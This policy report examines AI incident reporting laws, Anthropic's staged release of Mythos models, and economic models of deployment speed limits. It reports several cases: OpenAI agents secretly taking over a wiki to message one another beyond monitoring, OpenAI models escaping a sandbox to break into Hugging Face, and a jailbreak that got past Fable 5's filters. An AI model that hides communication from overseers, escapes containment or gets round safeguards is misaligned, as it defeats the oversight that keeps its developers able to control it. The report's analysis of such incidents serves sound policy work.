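Providers can also miss what their own agents do. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another there in about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, no monitoring system caught this, and outside researchers found it. OpenAI's leaders then knew about it for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September.

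### Sexualised pictures from Grok

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Users can ask Grok for a picture in a public post, and its account replies publicly. People had apparently been using it to undress others in photographs for some time, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), but the practice reportedly surged after xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for making images and videos. Unlike OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, Grok's image tool appears to have had no safeguards against undressing people.

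Researchers could count the pictures because they were public. Computer Weekly describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Of the images it examined, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. Bloomberg cited other researchers who estimated that users were making up to 6,700 undressed images an hour. These figures show that the behaviour was common and not limited to a few experts, but they don't measure how many pictures were abusive, since some people may have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people.

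| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 | Users post the pictures that AI Forensics later studies |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain |
| Around 9 January | X limits the image tool to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | xAI limits image editing for all Grok users |
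| 3 February | Ofcom sets out the limits of its powers over chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | EU ban on systems that make such images takes effect |

X at first said that it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). This response treated users as the problem, although X's own tool was making the pictures. When X limited the tool to paying subscribers, the British prime minister's office said the change merely turned unlawful images into "a premium service" and proved X could act quickly when it wanted to, according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*.

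The wider limits came on the evening of 14 January, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Taylor Wessing writes that they reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok assistant on X, and that they worked partly by blocking requests from particular countries. The next morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear with Grok.

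Musk said Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts produced something unexpected, the company would fix the bug immediately. Hacking does not explain how Grok, with no apparent safeguard, produced thousands of pictures an hour. Testers could have found the problem before release by typing in a few requests. As with OxyContin, the maker could foresee the misuse, though the number of people who took part was a surprise.

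Regulators responded within days. Ofcom opened its investigation a week after contacting X, and could fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California opened its own investigation. The Irish regulator discussed the reports with the European Commission, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). On 15 January Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's changes but kept the investigation open.

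Britain's Online Safety Act regulates platforms on which people share content, and it turned out not to cover every chatbot. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that the Technology Secretary promised to close this gap, to ban "nudification" apps through a bill already before Parliament, and to bring into force a law against creating intimate images without consent.

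### Who was in a position to notice

Anthropic found the espionage campaign in its own records and acted without outside pressure. But outsiders learned about the campaign only when Anthropic chose to publish, and they still cannot check much of what it wrote. The evidence about Grok was public from the start, so researchers, journalists and regulators in several countries could judge it for themselves.

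Public evidence is also incomplete, because outsiders could count the pictures posted on X but not those made in private. X's changes in January were reportedly limited in the same way, since they applied to the public replies but not to the assistant.

xAI did not lack information. It runs Grok on its own servers and could see how people used it, much as Purdue could see who prescribed OxyContin. Companies can monitor their products thoroughly and still do nothing about what they see, especially if the harmful use is popular. Regulators who rely on monitoring by providers therefore need some way to check what the provider saw and when.

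### Eleven months to a ban

The EU responded through its "AI omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Commission had proposed it in 2025, before the Grok pictures became news, to make the Act easier to comply with. According to a document from the Council of the EU, the proposal would lighten companies' duties in several ways, including by dropping the requirement that they follow a standard plan for post-market monitoring.

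During the negotiations, legislators added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The same package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

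A rule was in force about eleven months after the first reports on Grok, which is fast for new legislation. The FDA took about a year and a half after the first news reports of crushing to strengthen OxyContin's label, even though it didn't need a new law. The EU was lucky with its timing, as it had been with ChatGPT, because legislators could add the ban to a text they were already considering, and a new proposal would have taken longer.

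X had already limited its tool more than ten months before the ban took effect. The ban did little for the people in the original pictures, but it prohibits X from lifting those limits in Europe and other companies from offering a similar tool there. Because the ban does not depend on a compute threshold or a test of the model's abilities, it covers small image generators as well as large ones. It will be hard to enforce against programs that people have already downloaded.

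The omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. According to a European Parliament summary, there are exceptions, mainly where another regulator already supervises the sector. Grok appears to be one of the systems covered, since xAI builds it on its own models. The AI Office would then be responsible for both the model and the product, and could act without waiting for a national authority.

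### Deadlines for reporting incidents

If companies hold most of the evidence of misuse, governments can require them to hand some of it over. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. California and New York have also passed reporting laws.

| | EU Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
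|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025; the Commission can enforce the underlying duty since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
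| Who receives the report | AI Office | State emergency office; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | State AI office |
| What the public sees | No routine publication | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Reports are exempt from public records law |

The American deadlines look strict, but they apply to very few events. California's list of "critical safety incidents", as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) sets it out, has four main entries:

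- theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk";
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

New York's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026). It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), and the state opened its online portal for large developers on 10 November.

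Probably neither law would have required a report on the Claude Code campaign or the Grok pictures, since nobody is known to have died or been physically injured and neither case reached the scale of a catastrophe. The Code covers more kinds of incident. The espionage looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. The pictures arguably did serious harm to people's rights, which has a fifteen-day deadline, provided that the Code applied to the model behind the tool.

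Drug regulation starts from reports of much smaller events, and analysts look for patterns among thousands of them. A system that collects only reports of disasters cannot reveal a pattern before a disaster happens. But AI developers see a huge number of minor misuses, and an agency with a few dozen staff could not read a report on each.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's fifteen days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, as Fisher Phillips described the law when Hochul first signed it, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that takes a month to reach that conclusion could still report on time. Anthropic's ten-day investigation would have fitted within California's limit but not the Code's five days, unless the company had sent a first report before it finished.

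### What governments have learned so far

California has not published anything yet. Under the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the first summary from the state's emergency office is due from 1 January 2027. Officials may pass individual reports to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them through records requests. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and these summaries are confidential too.

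OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face was an early test of the law. An official from the emergency office told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, and the law's provision on deceptive models excludes behaviour during safety evaluations, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

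Later that month, OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify*, a review of the law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also concludes that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). This conclusion matters beyond California because New York and Illinois have copied much of California's approach.

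Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, made a similar complaint. He said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. He was right about how the news arrived, but OpenAI may not have broken a rule. The Act exempts research, and the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible.

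The Commission may now test the limits of that exemption. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and, over a similar incident, Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its earlier questions.

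The EU has received at least one incident report. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent one about the agents' May takeover of the German wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission did not publish the report or say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met a deadline. It is also unclear which deadline applied because, according to The Next Web, the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm.

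Outside researchers found the wiki, and a reporting deadline has no effect until the developer knows there is something to report. California therefore also accepts reports from the public, and the AI Office takes complaints from anyone. Those channels suit a case like Grok, where people could see both the harm and the product that caused it. They would have been of little use against the Claude Code campaign, because the victims could at most see that somebody had broken in and could not tell which model the hackers had used.

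## Claude Mythos Preview: release to selected users first

A company that already suspects how people will misuse a model can limit who gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and offered it to about fifty organisations instead of the public. Adaptive licensing for drugs also starts with a small group, but in this case no regulator chose the group or set conditions for enlarging it.

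### What the model could do

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a day of checks on whether it might damage the company's own systems. Over the following weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of a computer.

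AISI confirmed much of this in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In expert-level exercises, where a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI warned that this network had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore showed only that it could attack small, poorly defended systems once it was inside.

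A month later AISI tested a newer version. It finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a simulation involving industrial equipment in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If a regulator had licensed the model on the April evidence, that evidence would have been out of date by May.

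### Why Anthropic held it back

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risks. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies each major model, Anthropic wrote that its decision to hold the model back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its risk assessment under the policy covered two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, models acting against their developers' wishes, and the automation of research, but not cyber attacks. The company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

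So that policy would not have stopped Anthropic from selling the model to everyone. Anthropic decided against a general release because the skills that help defenders find flaws would also help attackers. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires developers to consider large-scale cyber attacks every time.

Anthropic also admitted that its tests were becoming less useful. The model scored near the maximum on many of the most objective ones, so the company had to rely on trends and its staff's opinions. Late in the process, it found oversights that could have made it underestimate what the model could do.

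### What fifty organisations learned

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were eleven companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than forty other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised a public report within 90 days.

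The report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), came after 45 days. The partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, which rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real flaws and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

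Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of all findings, and calculated that fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. The findings seem to include minor and unchecked flaws, so these percentages make progress look worse than it would for serious flaws alone, but most findings were unfixed in both counts.

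The security expert Bruce Schneier was more critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic kept back the details. Some secrecy was reasonable, because software companies normally withhold details until users have had time to install a fix. Schneier has a point about finding flaws, since Anthropic itself says that many models on general sale can find large numbers of them. His claim is weaker if it also covers using flaws to attack. AISI, which is outside the company, found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of the simulated attack, compared with 16 for the next best model.

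### How access widened

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale; selected partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both new models after a US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to all users; some US organisations already have Mythos 5 back |
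| 21 August | Business customers can scan their code with Mythos 5, without direct access to it |
| 6 October | Security workers can apply for Mythos 5.1 in three tiers |
| November | Fable 5.2 goes on general sale; approved users can get Mythos 5.2 |

The June expansion added power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

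Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has filters, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic made the filters strict enough to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Blocked requests go to a less capable model. Which uses are permitted therefore depends on the filters and the user.

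In August Anthropic found a way to let more people benefit from Claude Mythos 5 without letting them give it instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a list of flaws or a suggested repair, so a customer cannot ask them to write an attack.

Since October, people who need the model itself have applied through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

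| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity, type of work, basic security controls | Also proof of experience, such as certificates or accreditation | Also authority to test such systems, and a reason the lower tier is not enough |
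| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Target time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, and a security firm that wants to use the model for clients must apply again. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review.

Restricting Mythos alone would no longer be enough. On a test of simulated cyber attacks, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores of 76% for Mythos 5.2 and 62% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale with filters, scored 68% when Anthropic removed them. Much of the protection that came from withholding Mythos Preview in April now comes from the filters.

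OpenAI adopted a similar policy after criticising Anthropic for restricting Mythos. On 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to defenders whose identity it had checked, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a strategy the leading companies are converging on.

### The order of 12 June

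Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. If so, the order responded to an ability that people could already buy elsewhere. This is the account of the company that the order hurt, and the government may have had other reasons.

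Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic could not sell either model until the dispute ended, so it had a strong reason to settle quickly, whereas Makena's owner kept selling the drug through two and a half years of argument.

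The weakness of the June order was that nobody had agreed in advance what would justify one. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners, to score each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these. A scale like this would also suit gains from new scaffolds, which can likewise be judged by what users can now do that they could not do before.

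### Compared with a conditional licence

Under adaptive licensing, regulators use evidence from the first group of patients to decide whether to approve a drug for a larger group. Anthropic published what its first group of users found, but the reasons it gave for each later step in the release were better filters, products that don't give users direct access to the model, and checks on applicants.

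Anthropic also set no test in advance for a wider release. In April it said only that this would require progress on safeguards. On 22 May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and 18 days later it put Fable 5 on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the position had changed. There may be a good explanation, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. It also says that US government testers who examined the filters found them "extraordinarily strong", but outsiders had no published standard for judging whether the filters were ready.

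Anthropic can immediately narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. The June order shows that the US government can also stop access, though only by a blunt method.

Selected users were better placed to reveal the danger than the first patients to take a new drug. Defenders look for flaws, which is the first part of an attacker's work, while a cancer patient has no reason to crush a tablet. But few defenders try to get past filters, hide from a victim's security staff or break into somebody else's network. Researchers found the important surprise about Fable 5 by trying to defeat its safeguards. AISI's testers told the model to attack, and measured abilities that a company repairing its own code might never see.

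A small release also produces less evidence of misuse. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. For Mythos Preview, it had to rely on what they found in models that were already generally available, because so few people could use the new one.

The selected users also built scaffolds, which are software that divides up a program, searches the parts and sorts the results. By May, Anthropic was offering qualifying customers the scaffolds that it and its partners had written. Cisco published a specification for its own system. Scaffolds help defenders who use ordinary models, but people can attach a published scaffold to any model, including an open-weight one. A staged release can therefore lead to gains in other models that its access restrictions don't cover.

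### The case for and against staged access

The main argument for staged access is that it gives defenders time. Nine weeks passed between the Glasswing announcement and the general release of Fable 5 with filters. Mozilla and other companies that fix their own code used the time well, while volunteers maintaining open-source projects could not keep up. The advantage did not last long, because in May both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were already exceeding AISI's earlier forecasts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

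Staged access also makes misuse easier to trace. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 posed as employees of security firms, and checking identity and business records makes such impersonation harder. Anthropic generally requires approved users to let it keep records of their use so that it can look for misuse. It makes an exception for organisations that already have permission to use its strongest models without data storage.

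The strongest objection is that Anthropic judges its own product. It decides when the safeguards are good enough, and it earns money each time it widens access. No law requires it to continue releasing models in stages or requires its rivals to do the same. OpenAI chose to, but a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot offer access in stages. Anthropic itself says that regulation should set the rules for releases and apply equally to all leading developers.

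Staged access may also favour large firms, which can secure their products months before smaller competitors. This was a fair description of the first group in April, but it is less true now that an individual researcher with a paid account and a passport can apply for Defense Access. Small testing firms can apply for the second tier if they have been registered for a year and employ two certified testers. But Anthropic says in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* rules (2026) that it also considers the legal environment of an applicant's country, and takes more care with firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. A foreign electricity company's access to the top tier depends on a review in which the US government takes part.

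### Governments ask for a say

The announcement changed the debate in Washington. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). On 2 June the president issued an executive order on advanced AI that set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the export controls followed ten days later. Anthropic has since made a voluntary promise to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

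The EU got access to Mythos by negotiating. Many duties under the AI Act begin only when a company puts a model on the market, so officials have less leverage over a model that few Europeans can use. Anthropic agreed to provide Mythos to the EU after talks about the model's effect on cybersecurity, according to ChatAI's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos AI Cybersecurity Model Across 15 Countries*. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO reportedly received it too.

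A US House bill in July would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, override state laws, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

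By early December there were three main proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Each would also set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
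|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor or status | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Who would judge a new model | Developer, unless the regulator blocks it | Regulator | Developer, with officials watching |

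Trahan had introduced an earlier FRONTIER Act in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. That bill grew out of a longer House draft that Bullock called the best federal framework so far, but harmful as written because it would override so many state laws. The December version meets that objection. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases liked that the July bill relied on independent verifiers instead of fixed rules. But without binding standards, the regulator would have no agreed basis for blocking a model, which was the problem in June.

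The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported on 3 December, comes closest to a drug licence. It would have required Anthropic to get an official's agreement before selling Fable 5 to the public. The regulator would also have had to consider Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by November, and delays are likely if each version needs a full review. Approval depends on what testers know at the time, so a capability gain that users discover later would affect it only if the regulator reopened the case.

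The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the company earlier. They could have seen Mythos Preview in February, when Anthropic's staff started using it, six weeks before the public heard of it. They would also be there as new versions and scaffolds appeared. The draft would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, which would give companies a reason to keep looking for problems after release. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and within seven months of declining to sell a model to the public, Anthropic had made its third public release of a model in that class.

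## Proposed speed limits on deployment and the economics behind them

When Anthropic put a filtered model of the Mythos class on general sale in June 2026, no regulator had worked out whether that was too fast. Economists have studied the more general question of how quickly to widen access to a product that may have an undiscovered hazardous use. Their answers depend on whether anyone can undo a release, and on whether people discover hazards by using a product or by having more time to study it.

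### An example with two periods

Suppose a regulator decides who may use a new AI model in each of two periods. Full use benefits society by 1 per period. There is a 10% chance that the model has a hazardous use, which would cause harm of 30 per period of full use. The benefit and the harm are both proportional to the share of users given access. All the numbers are invented.

On average, one period of full use earns 1 − 0.1 × 30 = −2.

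| Policy | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone, with no way to recall the model | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Release to everyone, who are sure to find any hazard; recall if they do | −2 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Release to a tenth, who are sure to find any hazard; release to everyone if they find none | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Release to a tenth, who find a hazard one time in five | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

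In the third and fourth rows, users find any hazard during the first period. The regulator then recalls the model, and a recalled model earns nothing in the second period. With probability 0.9 there is no hazard and full use in the second period earns 1, so that period is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average. The two policies differ only in how many people are exposed during the first period.

In the last row, a lack of reported harm is much weaker evidence of safety. The probability that a hazard exists and the first users miss it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the total probability that they report nothing is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. If they report nothing, the probability of a hazard is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8.2%, and full release has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.082 × 30, or about −1.4. The regulator withdraws the model whatever the first users report, so the trial loses 0.2 without affecting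 the decision.

More generally, if the first users would find a hazard with probability q, a trial followed by full release earns 2.9q − 2.2, which is above zero only if q is at least 76%. For a staged release to be worthwhile, the first group must therefore be good at finding hazards as well as small.

The example also assumes that a tenth of the users do a tenth of the damage. If one attacker in the first group could do all the damage, the trial's payoff would be 0.1 − 3 = −2.9 in the first period and −2 overall, and the regulator should never release the model. This may be more realistic for large cyber attacks, which is a reason to choose the first users carefully.

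### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. If people will later learn more about the land's worth, preserving it has extra value, because they can still develop it later but cannot undo development. A comparison of average costs and benefits leaves this value out.

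The same result holds in the example if the chance of a hazard is only 2%. Full use then earns an expected 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.4 per period, so a release that nobody can recall earns 0.8 over the two periods and looks worthwhile. But if research will reveal by the second period whether the hazard exists, waiting earns 0.98, because the regulator gives up 0.4 now but avoids being stuck with a dangerous model later.

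Expecting to learn more does not always justify more caution. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a pollutant that builds up over time. People who expect better science may also expect to handle the damage better, which is a reason to pollute more now. For a common family of preferences, they found that expecting to learn justifies more caution only if people's wish to save for an uncertain future is strong enough compared with their dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher's argument is therefore strongest for all-or-nothing decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's parameters.

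### Learning over time or through use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, every sector can adopt a new technology that may prove to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, and their confidence grows at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Early adoption therefore increases the possible damage without helping people learn about the risk any sooner, so the best policy is to start slowly and speed up later.

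In their illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8%. They assume that half of the adopting sectors could not switch back, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay matters less when more of the gains lie far in the future. These figures depend on the values they chose and are not forecasts. Where damage is smaller than the benefit, they find that faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

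Companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who use the product. His model has two periods, like the example above. He compares the best first release with the one a regulator would choose if it expected to learn nothing. A regulator is "optimistic" here if release looks worthwhile on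 average even without learning.

| How people learn | If the regulator can reverse a release | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Release faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Under learning by doing, a regulator that can recall the product should release it to everyone or to nobody, because releasing it to a small group reveals little about its hazards. With the example's benefit and damage, it should release to everyone if the probability of a hazard is below about 6.5%. (Gans's draft prints a slightly higher threshold because of a sign error, but his derivation gives this one.) A regulator that cannot recall the product should release it to everyone at once only if the probability is below about 1.7%.

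Each assumption fits some of the evidence. AISI measured how well Mythos Preview could attack a simulated network without a public release of the model. But nobody knew how many people would crush OxyContin until it was on sale. Gans expects testing before release to work for drugs and buildings, but less well where the harm depends on how people respond.

His assumption that discovery depends on the share of users is doubtful for AI. The researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards were a tiny fraction of its users, and they found the weakness because they were looking for it. A small group of skilled testers can find far more weaknesses than its share of users would suggest, so the example favours a staged release only if the early users are such testers.

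Testing without any release would be better still if it found hazards as reliably as the trial. In the example, testing that was certain to find a hazard would earn 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the trial. If testing is already good enough to justify a later full release, the trial has to raise the chance of discovery by about 7 percentage points to make up for the 0.2 it loses.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

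*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines two kinds of learning in one model. Learning by doing comes from increasing a technology's scale through development or deployment. Learning by waiting comes from holding the scale fixed as time passes, as when a side effect takes years to appear. Learning by doing risks locking in a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

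The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level to which it would expand the technology if it had direct control and only its own evidence. The cap rises faster or slower as new evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and chooses its own pace.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of taxes and limits offers a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company may privately learn and however much more risk it wants to take than society does. The proof rests on several assumptions:

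- The technology is either good, so that more of it is always better, or harmful, so that more is always worse.
- Nobody can reduce its scale once it has grown.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks.
- The regulator can see the scale and enforce the cap.

If the company has no extra information, the regulator gets the same outcome as if it ran the technology itself. If the company stops below the cap, it has probably learned something bad. The regulator would also have wanted to stop on that evidence, because it is less willing to take risks than the company. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve the outcome.

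A tax does not offer this protection, as Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) showed in *Robust Technology Regulation*, using an earlier model where learning came only from scale. They worried that a company that sees no disaster would become slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to justify the risk to everyone else. Suppose the company in the example would bear only 6 of the 30 in damage. It gains from full release whenever the chance of a hazard is below 1 in 6, while society gains only when the chance is below 1 in 30. After the uninformative trial the chance was 8.2%, so the company would go ahead and society would lose. The 2024 paper recommends a fixed quota if the regulator learns nothing and an adaptive quota if the regulator does learn.

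Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that a regulator would have no reason to abandon the speed limit later if scale can take only a finite number of values. Under other schemes with the same worst-case guarantee, the regulator would be tempted to change the terms partway through. Companies that foresaw this might slow down on purpose to get looser rules.

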